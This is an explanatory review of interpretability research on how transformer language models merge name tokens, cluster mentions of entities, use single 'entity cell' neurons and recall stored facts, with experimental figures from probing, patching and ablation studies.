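# How transformer language models represent entities and relations

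## Transformers, entities and relations: the background

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. An entity is a particular thing that a text is about, real or invented, such as Paris, Alice or Box 3. Nothing in the network's design sets aside a place for entities, or for relations between them such as "capital of" or "is inside". Yet these models answer questions about people, cities and boxes, so the vectors must carry the information in some form. Finding out what form is a task for mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

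These experiments need direct access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the vectors it computes for a given text). Most of the evidence therefore comes from publicly downloadable, open-weight models with about 2 to 70 billion parameters, though some of the foundational work used far smaller networks. Whether the findings hold for the largest commercial systems is mostly unknown.

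### From tokens to logits

A model given the sentence "Alice lives in Paris" first splits it into tokens, the units of text it processes. Short, common words are usually one token each, while longer or rarer ones take several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). An entity's name can therefore span several positions, and researchers have to choose which to examine. They often choose the last token of the name.

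The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this description, in which the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and serves as a communication channel between layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer writes along a given set of directions stays there until another layer removes it. By the later layers, the vector at "Paris" may hold much more than the word "Paris", including information about Alice.

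Attention heads are the components that copy information from one position to another. In the sentence "Alice lives in Paris", a head at "Paris" can read from every word. A head at "Alice" can read only from "Alice" and whatever came before, because the architecture blocks access to later positions, so no vector at "Alice" can contain the fact that she lives in Paris. That fact can first appear at "Paris", and to answer a later question about where Alice lives, the model has to draw on that position or a later one.

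MLP neurons work within a single position. Each one detects a pattern in the residual stream and writes a vector back, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of a whole block of neurons as a sum:

Σᵤ g(x · inᵤ) outᵤ

Here x is the residual stream, inᵤ is the pattern that neuron u detects, g is a non-linear function and outᵤ is the vector the neuron writes. This resembles a lookup table in which the patterns are keys and the written vectors are values. A neuron might, for example, detect "lives in" and write a vector favouring place names, though most real neurons respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input.

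After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix to get a logit, or score, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At "in", a typical model would give high logits to the names of cities and countries. The model does this calculation at every position, but only the prediction at the last position extends the text. To write more than one token, the model appends the new token and runs again. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, each run uses only the trained weights and the text in the prompt.

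### Attention as a temporary relation between tokens

How much a head copies from each position depends on a matching step. From the current position i the head computes a query vector qᵢ, and from every position j that it can reach it computes a key vector kⱼ. The attention weight aᵢⱼ comes from the dot product of the two:

aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The head then adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼW to the residual stream at i, with W a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from and what it copies are separable matters, governed by different matrices.

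An attention weight is in effect a temporary relation between two tokens. The trained matrices determine what sort of match produces a high weight, but each weight is specific to one text and one head. This relation differs from the one a sentence states. In "Alice lives in Paris", "lives in" connects a person with a city, whereas a high attention weight from "Paris" to "Alice" means only that the vector for "Alice" contributes heavily to the vector for "Paris". The same head might link a verb to its subject in the next sentence.

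The best-understood example is the induction head. Given a text of the form [A][B] … [A], it raises the probability that [B] comes next. Suppose the text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". In an early layer, a "previous token" head copies information about the first "cat" into the residual stream at "sat". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" computes a query that matches this information. It attends to "sat", copies it, and raises its logit. The mechanism needs two heads in sequence, which is why Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. It also works on repeated strings of random tokens, so it cannot be a memorised table of common word pairs.

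An induction head gives a model some ability to pick up facts from a text. If "Alice" was followed by "Liddell" on page one, the head makes "Liddell" more likely after "Alice" on page two. But the head matches tokens, so if the story has two women called Alice, earlier mentions of both match equally well, and this simple form of the mechanism cannot select between them.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training to see how much induction heads matter. They measured in-context learning, the tendency of predictions to improve as a text goes on, by comparing the error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. The ability appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in the same window in which induction heads formed. They argue that these heads, together with looser versions that match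 similar rather than identical tokens, may account for most in-context learning. They rate the causal evidence as strong for small models made only of attention heads. Their evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning in large models is only correlational, and they rate it as medium.

### Relation triples and where a fact can reside

Researchers usually write a fact as a relation triple of subject, relation and object, for example (France, capital, Paris). The order matters, since (Paris, capital, France) is false. The sentence about Alice becomes (Alice, lives in, Paris).

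A model can get such a triple from stored knowledge or from the current text. Stored knowledge consists of facts that training left in the weights, and it is available whatever the prompt contains. Facts stated in the current text exist only in the activations and are lost when the text is removed. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses an example that needs both. In the text, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. To answer, the model has to get the link between Bob and Thailand from the text and the triple (Thailand, capital, Bangkok) from the weights.

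The example is harder with two people than with one. If it mentioned only Alice, a model could answer with the capital of the only country in the text. Because it also mentions Bob, the activations have to keep France linked to Alice and Thailand to Bob, which researchers call binding. One proposed mechanism is a binding ID, a vector added to the activations for an entity and its attribute to mark them as a pair.

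Experimenters use different prompts to test what a model learned in training and how it uses the text in front of it. They can test stored knowledge by asking about a famous landmark, since the prompt can leave the fact out. To test how the model uses the text, they pair an ordinary first name with an arbitrary city, so that the model cannot have learned the answer in training. Results from one kind of test are weak evidence about how the model would do on the other.

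### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, without changing the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which has long been used to study language models and has many critics. If a probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

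Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a clear case of the gap. They took 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and recorded Llama-2-7B's activation at the last token of the name. They then fitted linear probes for birth year, each of which picks out one direction in activation space. To test whether the model uses a direction, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's value along that direction with the second's. If the model relies on the direction, the predicted decade should move towards the second person's.

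An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, with a mean squared error of 0.07 on a scale where the birth years have a variance of 1. But swapping along its direction left the error, measured against the second person's decade, at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, fitted the data less well (0.25) but reduced the swap error to 7.1. A direction optimised for the swaps reduced it to 6.4.

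The explanation is short enough to give in full. Along any one principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between that direction and the birth year, σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. With λ = 0, a direction along which activations hardly vary gets an enormous weight from a tiny chance covariance, and the probe fills up with directions that have no effect on the output. The fit figures come from the same names that the researchers used to train the probe, which flatters the least-squares version. Testing on new names would help, but Emneby and colleagues note that a correlation can persist in fresh data without the network ever using it.

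Other work supports this. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes probes that recover a property well above chance even when the property is random noise with respect to the model's task. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many separate features and examined a probe for truthfulness. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

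A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. To guard against this, researchers usually run a control task, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which they assign random labels to the words and check that the probe does much worse on those labels. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because a different classifier might have found it. Researchers therefore often use probes to shortlist layers and heads, then intervene on them. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends this practice for any claim about function.

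### Activation patching

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every layer and position shows which activations carry this information.

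The choice of prompts determines what the map traces. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces the entity, and swapping the English prompt for an Italian one traces the language. Swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" traces the relation, since only the requested attribute changes. Parts of the model that behave identically in both runs don't appear on the map, however much they contribute. For instance, comparing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden will not reveal components that respond to political leaders in general.

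In one example, Lincroft and colleagues took the layer 20 vector at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and inserted it into a prompt about the Colosseum, which changed the completion from "Rome" to "Paris". When they translated the same vector directly into vocabulary tokens, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. The vector seems to hold information about the landmark, and the rest of the prompt, which calls for a city, seems to determine which part of that information the model outputs.

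The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run without it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying the other way tests whether the original activations were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit (a set of components that together carry out one computation) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination raises the logit for "Prize". If the input is random words, restoring only the head's output does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output is enough. If the input is the intact phrase, corrupting either output breaks the completion, so this experiment identifies the head, which the first would miss.

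Unlike probing, patching shows cause and effect, but only for the prompts tested. Technical choices also affect the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the effect could lead to different interpretations.

### Ablation and steering

Ablating a component means removing its contribution, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. If a behaviour disappears when the component is ablated, the model needed that component for the behaviour, at least under the conditions of the test. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads, which provide part of the strong causal evidence for induction heads in small models.

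If the behaviour survives ablation, the conclusion is less secure, because other components may have compensated. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a model should answer "Mary", and researchers have identified heads that copy her name to the end. When they ablate those heads, backup heads that normally do little begin copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups replace about 70% of a lost effect, so an important head can look like a minor one. Ablation can also make a head look more important than it is. The head may never output zero in normal use, so setting its output to zero may do damage by giving later layers unfamiliar input.

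Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream instead of removing the direction. A researcher finds a direction u associated with a property and changes the residual stream from x to x − αu, where α sets the strength. Ferrando and colleagues report that subtracting a direction for positive sentiment in this way is enough to make a model write negative text. This shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model uses it in ordinary text. The doubt is greater when α is large enough to push the activations beyond their usual range.

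### Five tests of a stable entity representation

People are thought to keep track of entities as stable objects, which stay the same under a new name or in a new place. For a model to do likewise, its vectors would have to meet several separate demands:

1. **The same across names.** "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" should lead to a shared representation, so that a change to one carries over to the other.
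2. **Distinct from other entities.** Paris in France and Paris in Texas should have different representations despite the common token.
3. **Reachable from any of its facts.** A model that gets from France to its capital should also get from Paris to the country whose capital it is.
4. **Bound to its attributes.** With Alice in Paris and Bob in Bangkok, each city should stay with the right person.
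5. **Correctly updated through change.** Once the text has Alice move to Rome, questions about her present home should get "Rome", and Bob should still be in Bangkok.

These five tests are one way to organise the evidence, and other lists would be defensible. A model may pass some and fail others. It could keep Alice and Bob apart but still place Alice in Paris after she has moved away, or it could connect both of Twain's names to one representation that is reachable from his name but not from the titles of his books. Correct answers alone cannot settle any of the five, because a model might reach them by a shortcut that involves no lasting representation of the entity. A successful probe also shows that the information is present in the model. The most persuasive evidence comes from changing the supposed representation and finding that the model's answers about that entity change accordingly,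 while its other answers stay the same.

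## Whether different mentions of one entity share a representation

A text may refer to the same man as "Barack Obama", "Obama" and the misspelled "Barak Obama". If a model represents each entity as a stable object, all three mentions should lead to the same representation. Most names take several tokens, though, so the model has to combine a mention's tokens into one representation before that mention can be compared with others.

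### Merging the pieces of a name

Tokenizers often split words into pieces that mean nothing on their own. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Similarly, neither "Neil" nor "Young" alone identifies the singer. Researchers call the step that merges such pieces detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian".

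Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a word's last token is the first position that can represent the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does. They ran Llama-2-7B on text with words that its tokenizer splits, saved the vector at each word's last token, and inserted that vector into a new prompt to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input in training. For 23% of the words, no layer's vector led the model to repeat the word.

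They also split words that normally have one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Because the model has its own input vector for "cats", they could compare it with the vector at "ts". By layer 15, the original word was the closest match in the vocabulary for more than 80% of the words. In a harder test with typos, the vector at the end of a misspelled word matched the correct word about 40% of the time. Three other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

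For names, the main evidence is that the vector at the last token soon loses its record of the tokens that make up the name. The vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, loses its record of both words. Feucht and colleagues found this by training linear probes to read from a vector which token stood at that position and which tokens came just before it. They applied the probes to 5,063 prompts about well-known subjects, all of which Llama-2-7B completed correctly. The probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name. It did not fall like this at other tokens, which suggests that the drop is not a general failure of the probes. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole name. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3-8B.

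Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to study how a model merges the tokens of a split word. They measured how closely the late-layer vector for a split word matched the vector for the same word as a single token. In Llama-2-7B, the match was 0.91 for "po" + "or" and 0.48 for "err" + "or", where 1 means the same direction. Both splits end in the same token, so the difference must come from the first token through attention. They copied the attention output of layer 1 at "or" from the run on "poor" into the run on "error". Across 6,409 pairs of this kind, the swap moved the second word's vector 53% of the way to a proper representation of the first word.

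Other pairs of words shared their first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these, swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention heads therefore carry information about the first token to the last position, where MLP neurons combine it with the last token. Attention heads and MLP neurons have these same roles in all twelve models in the study. The process takes 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

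When the merging fails, the model can treat the end of a word as the start of another. Given "advanced" as "advance" + "d", Llama-2-7B predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet". Busigin and Pinter could study only words that also exist as single tokens, because they used the single-token vector for comparison. Their account of the mechanism may therefore not extend to names that always take several tokens, such as "Neil Young".

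### Do mentions cluster by entity?

Merging gives one vector per mention. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the vectors for different mentions of an entity lie close together and separate from those of other entities. The paper uses about 160,000 English sentences from ZELDA, a dataset that labels each mention with the entity it refers to. After entities with fewer than five mentions were dropped, the data covered 7,877 entities and about 24,000 names for them.

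They ran five models on these sentences and recorded the vector at the last token of each name. A model processes a name before the words that follow it, so they entered every sentence twice in a row and used the vectors from the second copy. Their results therefore describe a model that has already processed the whole sentence once.

To score a model, they averaged the vectors for each entity's mentions and assigned every mention to the nearest average, which sorts the mentions into one cluster per entity. Purity, which resembles precision, is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity. Inverse purity, which resembles recall, is the share of an entity's mentions that land in its own cluster. Suppose the data contain ten mentions of Barack Obama, and nine of them fall in his cluster along with three mentions of Michelle Obama. Purity is then 9/12, or 0.75, and inverse purity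 is 9/10, or 0.9. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

In the example it comes to 0.82.

Sakata and colleagues then looked at how F1 changes with two kinds of difficulty, ambiguity and variability. A name is ambiguous if it refers to several entities about equally often. In their data, "Ohio" nearly always meant the state, whereas "Oxford" could mean the city, the university, a town in Mississippi or a parliamentary constituency. An entity is variable if its names have few letters in common, as with "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". The main scores of 0.66 to 0.9 are in effect averages of F1 over the range of each kind of difficulty, at each model's best layer.

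| Source of the vectors | One name, several entities | One entity, several names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| FastText (one fixed vector per word) | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| A new random vector for each mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The two columns group the data differently, so scores are comparable only within a column. In the first column, even random vectors score 0.67, because they give each occurrence of "Oxford" a different vector and some of that separation counts as correct. The second column tests shared representations more directly. Random vectors score zero there, and the four larger models score about 0.2 higher than FastText, which ignores context.

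The abilities to separate entities that share a name and to group different names for one entity both develop over the first layers. In Llama-2-7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state overlap at the input and form separate groups by layer 8. The score for entities with several names rises from 0.29 at the input to 0.82 at layer 8, then declines to 0.64 at the last layer, perhaps because the vectors there increasingly represent the next word.

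All of these scores come from vectors reduced to 20 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues reduced them because random vectors scored 0.99 in the full 4,096 dimensions. Each vector is included in its own entity's average, and in so many dimensions that is enough to make that average the nearest. In 20 dimensions random vectors scored 0.01, while Llama-2-7B still scored 0.91, against 0.93 with all its dimensions. The information that distinguishes entities therefore fits in a small linear subspace. It is clearest about a fifth of the way through the network, at layers 6 to 8 in Llama-2-7B.

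Sakata and colleagues found this subspace by linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to choose the directions that best separate the groups so, as with a probe, the model may not use what it finds. FastText vectors scored 0.85 on the full data after the same treatment, no worse than GPT-2, so the wording of the names accounts for much of the overall result.

When an entity's names share almost no letters, its mentions often don't form a single cluster. The basketball club Saski Baskonia also appears as "Taugrés", and its F1 score in Llama-2-7B was only 0.5. The model also answers questions about such entities less consistently. Sakata and colleagues asked it when organisations were founded and where they are headquartered, using each name in turn. The most common answer made up 71% of all answers on average for 20 organisations with similar names, compared with 39% for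 20 with dissimilar names. Confused representations would explain this, but organisations with many dissimilar names may also be more obscure.

A patching experiment gives some causal support. Sakata and colleagues took the vector from a mention of, for example, San Diego and put it in place of the vector for X in a question asking whether X refers to San Diego or San Francisco. With vectors from early layers, Llama-2-13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well an entity's mentions clustered.

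### Regenerating a name from one vector

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested, without entity labels, whether a model can write out a name from its own vector for that name. They saved the vector at the name's last token, fed it back in as input, and trained a second vector to serve as the instruction "write out this name". They did not change the model's weights, so a correct output means that the saved vector identifies the name in a form the model can use. They tested Pythia and Phi models with up to about 7 billion parameters on a standard collection of texts with the names marked.

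The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and vectors from the middle layers worked best. As a control, Morand and colleagues trained Phi-2 to do the same for random three-token stretches of text, and it reproduced only 9% of them. The last token of a name therefore holds far more information about the tokens before it than an ordinary token does. A model can rebuild "Star Wars" from a representation of the films without keeping the two tokens themselves, so this result does not contradict the erasure that Feucht and colleagues found.

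A name's frequency in a large training corpus mattered more than its length. The last vector was usually enough to reproduce a common name, but often not a rare one. When the original text was also available, Phi-2 reproduced 93% of the names, because it could find the name and copy it. Morand and colleagues could construct vectors that encoded almost any name, so the vector's capacity is not the limit. The model does not need to store a rare name in one place while the text is still available. For obscure entities, the vector at the last token may be only part of the representation.

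Their scoring also hides some evidence of shared identity because it counted only exact wording as correct. Given the vector for "Rangoon", Phi-2 wrote "Yangon", the city's present name, and for "Major" it wrote "John Major". Both count as errors, though we would expect them if different names lead to one entity. Other errors suggest the opposite, since the vector for "Guenther Huber" produced "Peter Huber" and the one for the basketball club "Alba Berlin" produced "Berlin".

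Morand and colleagues also applied the method to tokens outside names, which they call the Entity Lens. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the late-layer vector at "Lights" gave "Paris" and the one at "landmark" gave "Eiffel Tower". These results could mean that a description and a name share a representation. However, late layers also hold the model's guess about the next words, and "Eiffel Tower" is a likely continuation. Morand and colleagues present these examples as illustrations and do not score them.

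Averaging the vectors across all of a name's tokens made the name easier to recover but made it harder to retrieve a landmark's country. The best vector for an entity may therefore depend on whether it is used to recover the entity's name or to retrieve facts about it.

### Entity cells

Morand and colleagues also looked for where Phi-2 completes an entity's representation by switching off one attention or MLP block at a time. Beyond the first layer, no single block made a noticeable difference, so they concluded that the model builds the representation gradually and with much redundancy. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) describe a far more localised mechanism, in which single MLP neurons, mostly in early layers, each control access to stored knowledge about one entity. They call these neurons entity cells.

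To find them, they gave a model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted each activation a into a standard score:

z = (a − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts. They then ranked all neurons in all layers by a stability score:

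S = (mean z)² / (std z)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts about that entity. A neuron ranks highly if it responds both strongly and steadily. Suppose one neuron has z values of 9 and 11 for two prompts, and another has 2 and 18. Both average 10, but their standard deviations are 1 and 8, so they score 100 and 12.5. A weak, steady neuron with values of 1.9 and 2.1 would score 40 and beat the second one.

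The formula does not include other entities, so a high score does not show that a neuron is specific to Trump. A neuron that responded equally to every politician could score highest. Yona and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two prompts per entity, which can make individual results unstable.

They applied the procedure to seven models and 200 popular entities, mostly countries, cities, famous people, films and television series. Their main results concern Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers, where the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 198 of the 200 entities. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are also everyday words. The score may account for part of this pattern. Vectors in early layers contain little information from the surrounding prompt, so activations there vary less between prompts, which raises S. This cannot fully explain the pattern,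 because the top neurons by the same score were deeper and more scattered in models from other families.

To test whether these neurons affect recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. For Obama's neuron, this reduced recall of facts about him to 0.123, on a scale where 1 is normal, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons caused a substantial loss of recall for their own entity when suppressed, without disrupting the model.

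A factor of −3 makes the neuron write its usual vector in reverse and at three times the strength, which could damage recall even if the neuron isn't necessary for it. The result shows that the vector matters for facts about Obama in particular. Setting the activation to zero would test more directly whether the neuron is necessary.

They next tested whether one neuron is enough to recover facts about an entity when its name is missing. For example, they changed a question about Obama's spouse to "Who is the spouse of X?", inserted an average of many entities' vectors at X, and then added Obama's neuron. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable tokens. The correct entity's neuron recovered 63.3% of answers, compared with 1.8% for either the average vector alone or another entity's neuron.

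The contrast with the controls is large, but the 63.3% applies to a selected group. Yona and colleagues started with 262 questions, two for each of the 131 entities that had passed the ablation check. The model could answer only 109 of them with the name present, so they scored injection on those 109, and it succeeded on 69. Leaving out the rest is reasonable, since no neuron can retrieve a fact that the model lacks. But the figure also excludes the 69 entities whose neurons had failed the ablation check. Counted by entity, a single neuron was enough for 41 out of 79.

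They also adjusted the strength of the injection for each entity. They set the activation to

m + α(v − m)

where v is the neuron's usual value for the entity, m is its value for the average entity and α is the strength. With α = 1 the neuron has its normal value. Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 and reported the best for each entity, which they admit may be optimistic. At the upper end, the activation is far outside its normal range. The wrong-neuron control suggests that brute force alone doesn't produce correct answers, but a single strength fixed in advance would be a fairer test.

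The most relevant experiment reran the neuron search with altered names. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its expanded form shared a neuron, and so did "Paris" written in several scripts, which is hard to explain by spelling. These tests show which neuron responds most steadily, but they do not show that suppressing it under one name also removes facts requested under another. That would be stronger evidence of a shared representation. Mark Twain is among the 200 entities, but his neuron did not pass the ablation check.

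Sometimes different entities share a neuron. Japan and the Empire of Japan understandably have the same top neuron. So do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. In the last two pairs, this seems to be because the names share a word, which suggests that some of these neurons still depend on the tokens in the name.

The effects were weaker in the other six models, though the drop was smallest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a further-trained version of the same network. It had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 passed the ablation check. In Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again in early layers, but the Obama and Trump test was noisy, so Yona and colleagues used London and Paris as a clearer example. Far fewer neurons passed outside the Qwen family. The injection test in this table requires the answer to regain at least 30% of its normal probability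 and to beat the controls by a set margin.

| Model | Neurons that passed the ablation check, out of 200 | Of these, also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models from other families, altered names led to exactly the same neuron only 30 to 50% of the time. Even in OLMo, the best of them, ablation also reduced recall for the control entity. These models may represent an entity across several neurons, which a search for one top neuron would miss. They still recall facts about famous people, so a model can recall such facts without a single dominant neuron.

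Another limitation is that all 200 entities are popular. Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency strongly affects how much of the name one vector holds, so the finding that Obama has an entity cell may not extend to a village or a minor novelist.

### The comparison with grandmother cells

The title *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* alludes to a long debate in neuroscience about whether a single brain cell can represent a complex concept. According to the grandmother-cell hypothesis, a person might have one neuron that represents their grandmother. "Concept cell" is a looser term for a cell that responds selectively to a particular person or thing but need not be the only one that does. This fits with sparse coding, in which a small group of neurons represents each concept. Yona and colleagues cite a 2008 article by Quian Quiroga and others whose title describes coding in the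 brain's medial temporal lobe as "sparse but not 'grandmother-cell'".

Some neurons in Qwen2.5-7B resemble the proposed grandmother cells. Changing one of these neurons can selectively affect recall of one entity, and the same neuron can respond to quite different written forms of the entity's name. Yona and colleagues call the evidence "broadly consistent" with the grandmother cell hypothesis for many entities, but do not claim that the hypothesis is a complete explanation.

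A grandmother cell in the strict sense would respond to only one entity. The experiments cannot establish this because they compare each neuron with a limited set of controls, and the overlap between Troy and Helen of Troy is already a counterexample. More than a third of the entities in Qwen2.5-7B had no neuron that passed the ablation check.

The neuron also does less than the hypothesis says a brain cell does. It does not contain what the model knows about Obama. Later layers use the vector it writes to retrieve the facts, so suppressing the neuron probably blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights. The neuron also acts only at the current token, so after the text moves past Obama's name, any remaining information about him is in the vectors at earlier positions. The search used prompts in which the entity was the subject, so it does not show whether the same neuron plays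 any part when Obama is the answer.

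## How a model recalls a stored fact about an entity

After merging the tokens of a name into one vector, a model still has to get from that vector to facts about the entity. The prompt "The capital of France is" does not contain "Paris", so the answer has to come from stored knowledge. The usual account of how a model finds it has three steps:

1. At "France", MLP neurons in the early and middle layers add information about the country to the residual stream. The vector there begins to favour related tokens, such as "French", "Europe" and "Paris". Researchers call this subject enrichment.
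2. At "is", attention heads copy in information from "capital", so the vector there comes to represent the relation that the prompt asks about.
3. In later layers, attention heads at "is" attend to "France" and copy out the attribute that matches the relation. This raises the logit for "Paris".

In this prompt "capital" comes before "France", so the vector at "France" can already contain information about the relation. In "France has its capital in", the relation comes after "France", so enrichment at "France" has to happen without information about which fact will be needed. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar picture as "canonical", but also lists refinements, including evidence that several mechanisms each add to the answer.

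### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for the vectors that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They used a form of activation patching they called causal tracing, mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers.

With a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer, "Seattle". They then restored one vector at a time from a run without noise. The indirect effect of a restored vector is

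IE = P(answer | noise, vector restored) − P(answer | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of MLP layers at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

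They then restored a vector in an early layer but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. This removed the restored vector's effect, whereas holding the attention outputs instead did not. The early vector therefore seems to identify the subject, while the MLP layers above it supply the information the model needs to answer.

### How the attribute reaches the last token

Causal tracing shows which vectors can restore an answer, but not how information travels between tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this flow of information in the same GPT-2 model and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. It used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which that model completed correctly.

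Enrichment was measured by translating the vector at the subject's last token into vocabulary scores, taking the top 50 tokens, and counting how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2, even the best of the subject's input token vectors, which no layer had yet processed, averaged only 19%.

For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". But this measure counts related words whether or not they reflect true facts. "Sukarno", Indonesia's first president, produced "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

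Setting the MLP outputs to zero in ten consecutive early layers cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. MLP layers therefore produce most of the enrichment in GPT-2, and GPT-J showed a similar trend.

Geva and colleagues tested when information reaches the end of the prompt by stopping the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens over several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information from the relation before it receives information from the subject, regardless of their order in the prompt.

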